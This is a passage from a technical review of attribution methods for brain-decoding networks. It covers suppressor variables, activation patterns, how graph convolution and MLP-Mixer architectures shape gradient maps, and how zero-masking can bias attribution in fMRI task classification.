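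An atlas of 268 regions gives 35,778 connections. Adkinson and colleagues ranked these by how strongly each correlated with the outcome, using only the training data, and divided the ranking into ten non-overlapping groups. They fitted a separate model to each group. Their main model adds up a person's selected connections and fits a straight line from the sum to the outcome. They measured accuracy as the correlation r between predicted and actual scores.

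The lower groups did surprisingly well. In the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort (1,291 participants), r for executive function was 0.33 for the first group, 0.32 for the second and 0.31 for the sixth. In another cohort, the fifth group did slightly better than the first, at 0.16 against 0.14. Across three cohorts and two cognitive outcomes, the first group was not significantly better than the second, fifth, sixth or seventh. But that comparison used only six pairs of results, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

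Models built on the lower groups also predicted outcomes in new people, so their success did not just reflect peculiarities of one dataset. Adkinson and colleagues trained models in one cohort and tested them in another, in 12 combinations of cohorts and outcomes, and models using groups below the first predicted successfully in all 12. For example, when they trained models of executive function in the Philadelphia cohort and tested them in the Human Connectome Project's developmental cohort, r was 0.14 for the first group and 0.13 for the ninth.

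To compare the maps, Adkinson and colleagues sorted the connections by the brain networks they link, such as visual to frontoparietal. On average, maps from pairs of groups shared only 13% of their variance. For executive function in the Philadelphia cohort, the first and sixth groups had almost the same accuracy. However, connections between visual association and frontoparietal networks stood out only in the first group and mattered less in the second to fifth. The maps of the first and third groups shared just 0.5% of their variance.

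The design accounts for some of this difference. A connection in the first group can't be in any other, so if the first group includes many connections between two networks, fewer remain for the rest. The 13% is also an average of squared correlations, so it doesn't distinguish similar maps from opposite ones. This figure is good evidence that different sets of connections can predict equally well, but a poor estimate of how much two freely trained models would differ.

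With ridge regression, which can handle many correlated inputs at once, accuracy varied more between groups. It fell from each group to the next, and the first group was significantly better than the second. A ridge model with all the connections did worse than one with only the first group, so selecting connections improved prediction. But the selected connections did not represent the full model well. The map of a single group typically explained less than 40% of the variance in the full model's map of brain networks, and in two thirds of the comparisons the closest match was not the first group.

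The lower groups may predict so well because they repeat the information in the first group, as region B repeats region A, or because they contain many weak signals of their own that become useful when a model pools them. Adkinson and colleagues think both contribute. The strongest connections probably correlate with each other, so adding another one provides little new information, while weaker connections can together predict well if they are less correlated.

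One of their further tests supports the first explanation. When they recomputed the connections in the Philadelphia cohort as partial correlations, which remove the variance two regions share with the rest of the brain, accuracy fell more steadily from the first group to the last. It declined similarly in models based on the brain's physical wiring, measured with diffusion scans. Shared signal therefore probably explains part of why the groups did equally well with ordinary functional connectivity, though lower groups still made useful predictions in both of these analyses.

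These predictions are weak. An r of 0.33 means the predicted scores account for about 11% of the variance in the real ones. Many of the models also had a negative q², which means their squared error was larger than that from guessing the average score for everyone. Adkinson and colleagues respond that such a model can still rank people in roughly the right order, which is what r measures.

The lower groups' predictions could also reflect something other than the outcome, such as head motion. They remained significant after Adkinson and colleagues controlled for head motion, age, sex, minority status and socioeconomic status, but this doesn't rule out unmeasured confounds.

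Adkinson and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the type of model, whereas the graph network and the Mixer both received all 360 regions and could have used any of them. The Adkinson results show that accurate models of brain data can have very different maps, but not that two architectures given the same data will rely on different regions.

### Regions that help by cancelling noise

A region that carries no information about the target can still help a decoder, as in the first of Weichwald and colleagues' two cases. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the problem with two measurement channels, which can stand for two regions:

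$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Suppose the measurement from region 1 is x₁ = s + n and the measurement from region 2 is x₂ = n, where s is the signal of interest and n is noise, such as noise from the heartbeat. If s and n are independent and each has a variance of 1, region 1 alone explains only half of the variance in s, because half of its variance is noise. Region 2 alone explains none. But a model with weights (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ = s and predicts s perfectly. Both regions get the same gradient score, although region 2 contains no signal.

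A suppressor can even get the largest weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the first channel correlates with the label at 0.83 and the second at only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the label at 0.92. In such a case, keeping only the highest-scoring regions would make the map worse, because it would keep the suppressor and drop the informative region.

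The sign of the weight doesn't identify a suppressor either. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* describes two functional connections, one equal to a cognitive score minus head motion and the other equal to head motion alone. Adding them gives the cognitive score exactly, so both get a weight of +1.

Two accurate models can disagree about the importance of a suppressor region. Suppose the noise in the first example has a variance of 0.04 instead of 1. A model that uses only region 1 explains 96% of the variance in s, and subtracting region 2 raises this to 100%. A network might not learn the subtraction because training stops too early or because its architecture makes the subtraction difficult. Region 2 would have a gradient score of 0 in that network, but would tie with region 1 for the highest score in a network that learned the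 subtraction.

### Which scores fall for suppressors

All four kinds of score introduced earlier can give a suppressor credit. In a scan from the first example with s = 1 and n = 2, region 1 has a signal of 3 and region 2 has a signal of 2, so the model's output is 3 − 2 = 1. In the table, s and n are both assumed to follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero.

| Score | Region 1 | Region 2 |
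|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero | 3 | −2 |
| Masking with zeros | 3 | −2 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 3 | −2 |
| Observational Shapley value | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The observational Shapley value accounts for the correlation between the regions and still gives region 2 a nonzero score. Region 2 doesn't help prediction on its own, but it does once region 1 is known, and the Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the regions.

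Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a similar problem with two inputs and a label of +1 or −1. They found that gradients, integrated gradients, both kinds of Shapley value and a simple form of masking all give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated. So do three other common methods:

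- Permutation importance shuffles an input's values across cases and measures how much the error grows.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near one case.
- Counterfactual explanations look for the smallest change to the inputs that would change the decision.

Four methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One is the activation pattern, the remedy from Haufe and colleagues. Two others, FIRM and M-plots, are based on how the model's average output changes across real cases with different values of an input. The fourth is a Shapley value that divides up the explained variance instead of the output. It is zero only when computed from a single trained model, not when the model is retrained for every subset of inputs.

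The proofs cover a linear problem with two inputs, so they show what can happen but not how often. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same behaviour in more methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through a network's layers. It also concluded that the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

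Crediting region 2 is correct if the map is meant to show what the model uses. But under the definition used by Wilming and colleagues, an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, so region 2 is a false positive.

*Feature salience* (2026) warns that when researchers use attribution to discover what drives an outcome, methods that credit suppressors will systematically produce false discoveries. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that changing a suppressor can change the model's output without affecting the real target. If region 2's signal contains only the heartbeat, stimulating that region would not change the mental state that the model predicts.

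### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy turns the question around. The weights describe how to combine the regions to get the output. The activation pattern describes how strongly the output shows up in each region. It comes from a model of each region's signal,

$$x_j = a_j f + e_j$$

where f is the decoder's output and e_j is whatever part of the region's signal does not correlate with it. For simplicity, all signals here have an average of zero. Taking the covariance of both sides with f removes the last term and gives

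$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

For a linear model with weights w, this is the same as multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the regions and dividing by the variance of the output. In the first suppressor example, region 1 has a variance of 2, region 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is also 1. The output is s, with a variance of 1, so the pattern is

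$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Region 1 gets all the credit and the suppressor gets none. This step is often called the Haufe transform.

Haufe and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 64 channels in a square grid. The signal was in the two left corners and a much stronger distractor was in the two upper corners, so only the upper right corner contained the distractor without the signal. They trained three versions of logistic regression on 100 datasets. One version had no penalty on the weights, and the other two had different penalties.

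The raw weights in all three versions had large false positives in the upper right corner, and they differed a lot between versions. Their correlation with the true map was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with one penalty and 0.76 with the other. The transform corrected the false positives and removed most of the differences between versions, and all the resulting maps correlated with the true map at 0.96 or more.

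Real brain recordings rarely come with a true map, but EEG offers a partial check. Electrical activity from one place in the brain spreads smoothly across the scalp in a way we can predict from physics. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from the EEG of a person resting with closed eyes. A single source in the brain could explain each activation pattern with a correlation between 0.96 and 0.98, but the correlations for the raw weights were only 0.27 to 0.56.

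### Similar predictions give similar patterns

The activation pattern can be computed in the same way for a linear model, a graph network or an MLP-Mixer, because it requires only the region's signals and the model's outputs on the same scans. Researchers already use it with different kinds of model. *Multilayer meta-matching* computes the covariance between each functional connection and the predicted score, and *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* does the same with voxels for predictions built on a three-dimensional convolutional network.

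This puts a limit on how much two models' covariance maps can differ. If f and g are the outputs of two models, then

$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f) - \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, g)\big| = \big|\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f - g)\big| \le \mathrm{sd}(x_j)\,\mathrm{sd}(f - g)$$

where sd is the standard deviation. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a covariance can never be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. If two models give nearly the same output on every scan, sd(f − g) is close to zero, and the two maps must be nearly identical.

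The bound covers redundant regions as well as suppressors. In the example with A and B, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 produces the output s. If s has variance 1, the covariance map is (1, 1) for every such pair, so both regions get full credit. This is correct if the map is meant to show where the signal is present.

Some networks give more confident outputs than others, so it often makes sense to rescale the outputs before comparing them. If both outputs have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at ρ, a region's correlation with the output can differ between the models by at most √(2(1 − ρ)). This limit is 0.14 for ρ = 0.99 and 0.45 for ρ = 0.9, although real differences will usually be smaller.

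The bound requires similar predictions, which similar accuracy does not guarantee. Two models that each correlate with the true score at 0.95 must correlate with each other at 0.80 or more. In Adkinson and colleagues' study, the first and sixth groups reached only 0.33 and 0.31. At accuracies that low, the models' predictions can differ almost without limit, and could even have ranked most people in opposite order.

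Two highly accurate classifiers must give the same answer on most scans. In the 23-task comparison, STpGCN was right on 92.4% of the scans and the Mixer on 89.8%, so they agreed on at least 82.2%. They could still have differed on the remaining scans and in how confident they were. The published results do not include the correlation between their outputs, which anyone with the trained models could compute. If it were very high, their covariance maps would have to be similar, and the difference between their BrainNetX maps would have to come from how the two models respond to masked scans.

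### What the covariance map leaves out

A map that depends only on a model's predictions can't show how the model makes them. If one network uses only region A and another uses only region B, they may still make the same predictions, and their covariance maps will then be the same. To find out whether a decoder relies on head motion, or which regions it would need for data from a new scanner, researchers still need masking or another method for examining the model itself.

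A researcher can also learn little about the brain from a very accurate model's covariance map that they couldn't learn without the model. If the output f matches the target y exactly, Cov(x_j, f) equals Cov(x_j, y), which can be computed for each region from the fMRI data and the labels. Haufe and colleagues proved that for ordinary least-squares regression with one target, the pattern is proportional to Cov(x_j, y) even when the predictions are poor. With penalised models and deep networks, the two maps can differ, but they get closer as the predictions improve. Agreement between the maps of two accurate networks is therefore mostly a sign that both networks learned the labels.

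When a model is less accurate, its activation pattern can again give suppressor regions a nonzero score. Suppose a model in the first example has weights of (1, −0.5), so that it removes only half of the noise. Its output still correlates with s at 0.89, but the activation pattern is now (1.2, 0.4). Region 2 scores a third as high as region 1 because some of its noise remains in the output. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking how well a model decodes before interpreting its pattern.

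The covariance can also miss regions that matter only in combination. For example, two regions might each be +1 or −1 at random, with a task label that depends on whether they match. Neither region alone correlates with the label, so a perfect decoder has a covariance map of (0, 0), even though it needs both regions for every prediction. Deep networks can learn such combinations, and finding them is a main reason to use a deep network instead of a linear model.

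*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method intended to make the map reflect more of the model. PatternLocal first approximates the network near a single case with a linear model, using LIME, a Shapley method or gradients, and then converts that linear model's weights into a pattern. On a benchmark with known answers, it produced fewer false positives than the other methods tested. But gradients and LIME both depend on how the network responds to small changes in the scan, so the bound on the covariance map does not apply to PatternLocal, and two accurate architectures could again produce different maps.

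## How each architecture carries a region's signal to the output

When several sets of regions predict a task equally well, the architecture helps determine which set a network uses, because it makes some solutions easy to learn and others hard or impossible. A graph network averages each region's signal with its neighbours' signals, while an MLP-Mixer has separate weights for different parts of the scan. Small linear versions of both models show exactly how these differences change a gradient map. In the larger, nonlinear networks that researchers train on brain data, the same effects are plausible but often unproven.

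### Averaging over neighbours

The graph networks in the 23-task study build on a layer that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, designed for problems such as classifying documents in a citation network. Before its nonlinear step, the layer computes

$$H = S X W, \qquad S = D^{-1/2}(A + I)D^{-1/2}$$

X has one row of features per region. A has a 1 for every pair of linked regions and a 0 for every other pair, and adding the identity matrix I links each region to itself. D is a diagonal matrix containing each region's number of links, including the link to itself. The entry of S for linked regions i and j is 1/√(d_i d_j), where d_i and d_j are the regions' entries in D. Training adjusts the weights W, which are the same for all regions, but does not change S.

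Suppose the output f is a weighted sum of the entries of H, with readout weights R. The gradient with respect to the input is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X} = S R W^{\top}$$

If each region has only one number, W just rescales the map, and the regions' sensitivities are Sr, where r holds one readout weight per region. Nonlinear layers after the graph layer change R, but the gradient is still multiplied by S, so any network that begins with this layer has a gradient map smoothed over the graph.

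In a graph model with two linked regions, A and B, each region has two links, counting the one to itself, so every entry of S is 0.5. The output's sensitivity to each region is then 0.5(r_A + r_B), so the two regions get equal credit whatever the readout weights r_A and r_B are. A dense model has a separate weight for each region and may give all the credit to A. Both models can still predict perfectly if A and B are redundant.

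The same averaging can remove useful information. In the earlier suppressor example, a dense model can recover s by subtracting region 2's signal, n, from region 1's, s + n. The graph layer passes on only their average, which is proportional to s + 2n and explains just 20% of the variance in s, less than region 1 does alone. So a graph network may be unable to use a suppressor that is linked to the region whose noise it would remove.

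In a chain of three regions, A–B–C, A and C have two links each and B has three, counting each region's link to itself. The table shows how the readout weights translate into sensitivities.

| Readout | Weights on A, B, C | Sensitivity to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | 0, 1, 0 | 0.41, 0.33, 0.41 |
| Only A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.41, 0 |
| Average of all three | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.30, 0.38, 0.30 |
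| Weights that cancel the mixing | 2.45, −3, 2.45 | 0, 1, 0 |

When the model reads out only B, its neighbours A and C both get a higher score than B, because the layer divides by the number of links and B has the most. A reader of this map would conclude that A and C matter more than B, although the readout uses only B's row of H.

Suppose a region in the graph that Ye and colleagues built has exactly five neighbours, each of which also has five. In that region's row of the layer's output, its own signal and its neighbours' signals each get a weight of 1/6, or about 17%. Regions that correlate strongly at rest probably often carry overlapping information during a task too, so this graph would tend to spread credit over redundant regions.

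### When training can undo the mixing

Mixing does not always spread credit across regions. With the readout weights in the last row of the table, (2.45, −3, 2.45), the contributions of A and C each cancel to zero and B gets all the credit. Such weights exist whenever S has an inverse and each region has its own readout weight. The two-region graph has no such solution because its S has no inverse.

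A penalty on large weights pushes a graph model away from the correct solution, even where one exists. Suppose regions A, B and C carry independent signals with a variance of 1, and the target is B's signal. Training minimises the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. A trained dense model has sensitivities of (0, 0.91, 0) to the three regions, which is correct apart from a little shrinkage. The graph model has sensitivities of (0.24, 0.51, 0.24), so its map shows A and C as almost half as important as B, although neither carries any information about the target.

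Stopping training early has a similar effect. In this example, gradient descent starting from zero quickly learns the part of the solution in which all three regions have weights of the same sign. The part that cancels the neighbours takes 36 times as many steps to get equally close to its final value. Ye and colleagues list no weight penalty for their graph networks, but they trained all of them for 64 passes through the data. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the steps for each weight, so the factor of 36 would not carry over to their models.

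Averaging over regions before the readout rules out the cancelling solution because all regions then share one weight. The sensitivities in the chain are in the ratio 0.30 : 0.38 : 0.30 whatever the data contain, so B always gets 27% more credit than A or C. A nonlinear network with this kind of pooling has more freedom, but it still has no separate weights for visual or motor regions, so it can tell regions apart only by their signals and their positions in the graph. Ye and colleagues do not describe the readout of their graph networks, so it is unclear how strongly this limit applies to those networks.

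Other graph layers can avoid mixing altogether. Kipf and Welling started from a version with one parameter for a node's own signal and another for its neighbours, and merged the two to limit overfitting. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, studied networks that keep them separate:

$$h_i = \sigma\Big(W_1 x_i + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} x_j + b\Big)$$

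Here N(i) is the set of region i's neighbours and σ is a nonlinear function. If W₂ is zero, the network ignores the graph. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested whether training would lead to this solution when the graph is useless. They created data in which the label depended only on the sum of all nodes' features, and added random links. The network reached 94.5% accuracy with the links and 97.5% without them. It could have represented the better solution even with the links, by setting W₂ to zero, but after training the weights on the neighbours were larger overall than those on the node itself.

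They also analysed a one-layer linear network that adds up all its nodes, and proved that gradient descent need not find the solution without the graph, even with unlimited data. In such a network, the sensitivity to node i is

$$w_1 + \deg(i)\, w_2$$

where deg(i) is its number of neighbours. A correct map of their task would give every node the same score. If w₁ and w₂ are equal and positive, a node with five neighbours instead gets twice the score of a node with two. Well-connected regions could therefore stand out in a brain map just because of their position in the graph.

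Each of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' examples had its own graph, whereas Ye and colleagues used one graph for all scans in their 23-task study. That study therefore has no counterpart to Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' most dramatic result, an error of at least 25% after the type of graph changed. The formula also applies to a fixed graph, but only for networks that add up or average their regions.

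### More layers and longer time windows

A second graph layer multiplies the signals by S again. If the model in the chain reads out only A, region C has a sensitivity of 0 after one layer and 0.17 after two, because C's signal now reaches A through B. After many linear layers, the sensitivities approach (0.29, 0.35, 0.29). Reading out only C gives the same values, and reading out only B gives larger values in the same proportions. In any connected graph, each region's share of the map ends up proportional to the square root of its number of links, regardless of the readout.

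When a graph network has too many layers, the regions' features become so similar that later layers can hardly distinguish between them, a problem called over-smoothing. The graph networks in the 23-task study have only two layers, so they are far from this point.

ST-GCN and STpGCN also combine time points, using a window of weights that slides along each region's series. STpGCN's three pathways have windows of T/4, about T/2 and about T time points. If software rounds T/4 down, the widths for 15 time points are 3, 7 and 13, or roughly 2, 5 and 9 seconds. A trained gate then multiplies each window's output by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the region's signal. The gates can strengthen some regions relative to others, so the formula with S does not describe these two models exactly.

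A long window can average out noise in a slow response, and a short one can pick up a brief change. Window length could plausibly affect which regions a network relies on, since regions may respond at different speeds, but there is little evidence for this. ST-GCN and STpGCN use the same graph, so the graph cannot explain why their lists of top areas often differed. The differences may have come from STpGCN's extra pathways or from random variation between training runs.

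Ye and colleagues also trained one version of STpGCN without the middle pathway and another without the longest. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.0% without the middle pathway and to 91.2% without the longest. They did not publish maps for these versions, though such maps would have tested more directly how time windows affect a map.

### The MLP-Mixer's two steps

The Mixer builds its table of patches and features, Z, by multiplying every patch by the same matrix. Tolstikhin and colleagues define a layer as two steps:

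$$U_{*,c} = Z_{*,c} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(Z)_{*,c}\big) \quad \text{for every feature } c$$

$$Y_{p,*} = U_{p,*} + W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\mathrm{LN}(U)_{p,*}\big) \quad \text{for every patch } p$$

LN rescales the features of each patch to a common range, and σ is a nonlinear function. The first step, token mixing, mixes across patches, and the second, channel mixing, mixes across features. Each step adds its result to its input, so the original signal also has a direct path through the layer. After the last layer, the model averages over patches and applies a linear classifier.

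The Mixer averages at the end, like some graph networks, but W₁ has separate weights for every patch, so it can treat a patch containing visual regions differently from one containing motor regions before it averages. The architecture has no built-in tendency to share credit between regions that correlate at rest.

It does share weights in another way. Without the nonlinear functions and the rescaling, the sensitivity to the value at position q in patch p is

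$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{p,q}} = m_p\, e_q$$

for any number of layers. Token mixing determines the patch weight m_p, while the first matrix and channel mixing determine the position weight e_q. Suppose each patch holds two regions, the position weights are 1 and 0.2, and two patches have weights of 3 and 1. The four regions get scores of 3 and 0.6 in the first patch and 1 and 0.2 in the second. This model cannot favour the first region in one patch and the second region in another. Its map would depend on which regions happen to share a patch, and on their order within it.

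A real Mixer is nonlinear, so it can avoid this restriction. But it still applies the same first matrix to every patch, so the patches plausibly have some influence on its map.

### How a brain scan becomes patches

The rows of a region-by-time matrix follow the numbering of the atlas, so regions in adjacent rows need not be close together in the brain or have similar functions. In an image, by contrast, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Whether this difference matters depends on how the matrix is divided into patches.

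Ye and colleagues report only a "patch size" of 5. In Tolstikhin and colleagues' original design, patches are square, so each patch would contain five consecutive regions in the atlas at five time points. A scan with 360 regions and 15 time points would then have 216 patches of 25 values. In the linear version of the model, all 5,400 sensitivities would have to come from 216 patch weights and 25 position weights. If each patch instead held five time points from a single region, there would be 1,080 patches, and the atlas order would make no difference. The README of ncclab-sustech's public code does not explain the patches, but the source files should show which layout the model uses.

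Tolstikhin and colleagues showed when pixel order matters by training a Mixer and a convolutional network on photographs with the pixels rearranged, using the same rearrangement for every photograph. Moving whole patches and shuffling the pixels within them, in the same way in every patch, made no difference to the Mixer. When they shuffled pixels across the whole image, the Mixer's accuracy fell by about 45% and the convolutional network's by about 75%.

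For brain scans with square patches, reordering complete groups of five regions would not affect the Mixer, but regrouping the regions could. The size of this effect could be very different from that for photographs, which depend much more on which values are next to each other. Renumbering the regions would not affect a graph network, as long as the graph used the same new numbers.

The Mixer also has less built-in structure to rely on when data are scarce. Tolstikhin and colleagues found that it overfitted strongly even with about 9 million training images, and more than convolutional networks did, while the 23-task dataset has only about 24,600 scans. Ye and colleagues limited overfitting by randomly switching off half of the units during training, and the Mixer did well on new scans. But a model with fewer restrictions may have more ways to reach the same accuracy, so its map may vary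 more between seeds, although nobody has tested this for the 23 tasks.

### Does a graph improve predictions from brain data?

If graph networks predicted much better than other models, that would be a reason to trust their way of combining regions. In *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis*, Han, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using four datasets of people scanned at rest. They predicted autism diagnoses in ABIDE (1,009 people), sex in the Philadelphia cohort (504), and fluid intelligence in the Human Connectome Project (982) and the ABCD study of children (over 7,000).

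Han and colleagues gave their models functional connectivity instead of time series. Each region's features were its correlations with all other regions, and the same correlations determined the links of the graph. They varied the share of links they kept, starting from none, and trained each model ten times at each setting. Four standard graph networks, including a GCN, became less accurate on all four datasets as the share of links increased.

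Two more complex models, BrainNetTF and NeuroGraph, stayed about equally accurate as links were added. Both have connections that carry the unmixed input past the graph layers. When Han and colleagues removed these connections, accuracy fell with more links in these models too. This is good evidence that mixing itself lowered accuracy, since the models without links were otherwise the same.

Han and colleagues suspected over-smoothing, so they measured how similar the regions' features were in the last layer. Denser graphs generally made the features more similar, and models with more similar features predicted worse. This correlation was significant for all three models they examined, on every dataset. It does not prove that similarity caused the errors, because adding links could have increased similarity and errors separately.

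The inputs were already very redundant before any mixing. Han and colleagues found that their effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns among the regions' features, ranged from 7% to 38% of the number of features. Averaging emphasizes what the regions have in common over what distinguishes them, so it may be especially harmful with such inputs.

The graph networks in the 23-task study mixed time series instead. Ye and colleagues tried one to five neighbours per region and chose five because it gave high accuracy while keeping the graph sparse. This does not suggest that mixing reduced accuracy, but they did not report a version of STpGCN without links, so its lead over the Mixer could come from how it handles time.

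Models without a graph have also done well elsewhere. Popov, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for fMRI time-series classification*, introduced meanMLP, which applies the same small dense network g to the regions' signals at each time point and averages the results:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t)\Big)$$

The softmax turns the averages into probabilities. This model does not use a graph and cannot use the order of the time points. On resting scans, it classified schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease, autism, sex and age about as well as much more complex time-series models, and often better. It did worse than BolT, a Transformer designed for fMRI, on the two largest datasets. In a separate comparison, it did worse than SwiFT, a Transformer that works on whole brain volumes.

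Popov and colleagues then trained other models on scans with shuffled time points. An LSTM, a network designed for sequences, usually became slightly less accurate, while a standard Transformer sometimes improved. Much of the useful information in these scans therefore does not depend on time order. Popov and colleagues caution that this may not apply to scans of people performing tasks, such as those in the 23-task study.

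*BrainNetMLP* (Hou, Song and Kuruoglu, 2025) combined one dense network for functional connectivity with another for the frequencies in each region's signal. The combined model reached 72.6% accuracy on autism diagnoses in ABIDE and 79.8% on a classification task from the Human Connectome Project. Hou and colleagues report leads of about 1 and 2 percentage points over the next best model, but the first lead is smaller than the 1.7-point variation between runs. BrainGNN, a graph network designed for brain data, reached 60.1% and 62.5% on the same tasks.

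In these studies, graph networks and dense networks can both be among the most accurate models, depending on the inputs and the task, so accuracy is not a general reason to prefer a graph network's map to a dense network's.

### Maps from a model with and without a graph

Han and colleagues also built a model with two pathways, which allows a rare comparison of maps with and without graph mixing. One pathway is a linear model of all functional connections. The other is a graph attention network, which takes features from the regions' time series and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table compares the combined model with the best of the other models. The first two rows give the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the last two give the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

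| Dataset | Effective rank of connectivity features | Two-pathway model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE | 26 of 200 | 0.732 | 0.737 |
| Philadelphia cohort | 19 of 264 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Human Connectome Project | 50 of 132 | 0.247 | 0.270 |
| ABCD | 34 of 360 | 0.358 | 0.348 |

All four differences are smaller than the models' variation between runs.

In the ABCD children, the two pathways produced clearly different maps. The graph pathway's 20 highest-scoring regions were mainly in frontal and temporal cortex, within the central executive and default mode networks. Many of its strongest connections linked matching regions in the left and right hemispheres. The linear pathway spread its weights more evenly over the brain. Its top positively weighted regions were mainly in the ventral salience and somatomotor networks, and its top negatively weighted regions were mainly in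 the default mode network.

Han and colleagues interpret the two maps as complementary views of brain organisation, but the pathways differ in more than the graph. They received different inputs, and the graph pathway's map shows attention scores while the linear one shows regression weights. Training them together may also have made them differ more, because repeating in one pathway what the other already contributes does little to improve the model. The maps show that a single accurate model can contain two very different rankings of regions, but they don't show that graph mixing caused the difference.

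Popov and colleagues' attempt to map meanMLP suggests that a dense network may not pick out just a few regions. They computed gradients for people with and without schizophrenia and tested where the two groups differed. The differences were significant in so many regions that the researchers considered the attempt a failure. Their test measured differences between groups, not the size of each region's score, so the model could still have relied on some regions much more than others.

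### Could graph mixing explain the 23-task maps?

Gradient maps of simple graph networks provably spread credit between linked regions, but this can explain only part of the difference between STpGCN and the Mixer, because BrainNetX masks whole brain networks. If the redundant regions A and B belong to the same brain network, masking both has the same effect in a graph model as in a dense model, regardless of how each model splits credit between them.

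Most links in Ye and colleagues' graph probably connect regions in the same brain network, since both the graph and the 17 networks come from resting-state correlations. Sharing credit along these links would mostly leave the network scores unchanged, so it would not explain why the visual network ranked first so often in the Mixer but not in STpGCN.

The loss of contrasts between neighbouring regions is a more plausible explanation. Different pictures may produce different patterns across neighbouring visual regions, and a graph layer would blur these patterns. The Mixer could use them more directly and so rely more on visual areas. This is only a conjecture, and STpGCN can still recognise the four types of picture, so graph mixing does not remove all such information.

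One could test the effect of graph mixing by retraining STpGCN with S replaced by the identity matrix, which switches off the mixing and leaves the rest of the architecture unchanged. If visual areas then moved to the top of the map while accuracy stayed about the same, graph mixing would be the likely cause of their lower ranking in the original map. For the Mixer, one could retrain with the regions in several random orders. If its map changed more between orders than between random seeds, the grouping of regions into patches would partly determine which regions it highlights.

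## How the attribution method adds its own differences

An attribution method could produce different maps for a graph network and an MLP-Mixer even if both relied on similar information. The scoring formula is the same for both, but it requires altered inputs, and the two models may respond to those inputs very differently. This matters for the 23-task comparison because BrainNetX sets entire brain networks to zero, and neither model was trained on such scans.

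### What a network does with zeros

Masking is meant to measure how well a network performs without a region, but the network still has to receive some value for that region, and a zero still carries information. If researchers have standardised each region's signal, zero is the region's average. Even then, 15 zeros in a row form a flat line that real regions do not produce, and the masked region no longer rises and falls with its neighbours as it normally would.

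In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed how much harm this can do in image classifiers. They removed small patches from photographs and compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, which treats patches as separate tokens and combines them through attention. They blacked out the patches for the ResNet and left them out of the transformer's input.

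The ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Its prediction often changed even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its predictions were mostly unrelated to the original photograph. The transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) has similar examples, including a masked image of a panda that a ResNet-50 classified as a soccer ball.

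These comparisons varied both the architecture and the way patches were removed, so they do not show that transformers handle black squares better. The ResNet seems to have done poorly mainly because the inputs were unfamiliar, since it did much better after Jain and colleagues retrained it on images with half of the patches blacked out.

The colour used to replace missing patches can also affect attribution maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different replacement colours. For the ResNet, the top patches under one colour matched those under another almost as poorly as random selections would.

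The maps were also tested by masking the highest-scoring patches and counting how often the prediction changed. On the ResNet, masking with its own map changed the prediction no more often than masking with a map from another seed, a map from the transformer or a random map. On the transformer, its own map changed the prediction most often, followed by the map from another seed. A masking test can therefore distinguish between maps on one architecture but not on another.

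Brain decoders may be less affected, since replacing a region with its average signal changes the input less than covering part of an image with a black square. But BrainNetX also keeps one brain network and sets the other 16 to zero, which removes most of the scan. A simple check would be to give each model an all-zero scan. If the Mixer gave one of the 23 tasks a high probability on that scan, part of that task's score would come from the model's default answer rather than from any region.

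The Mixer cannot leave regions out, as the transformer can with patches, because its token-mixing weights require a fixed number of patches. A graph network that uses the same weights for all regions could drop a region and its links.

### Refilling and rescaling

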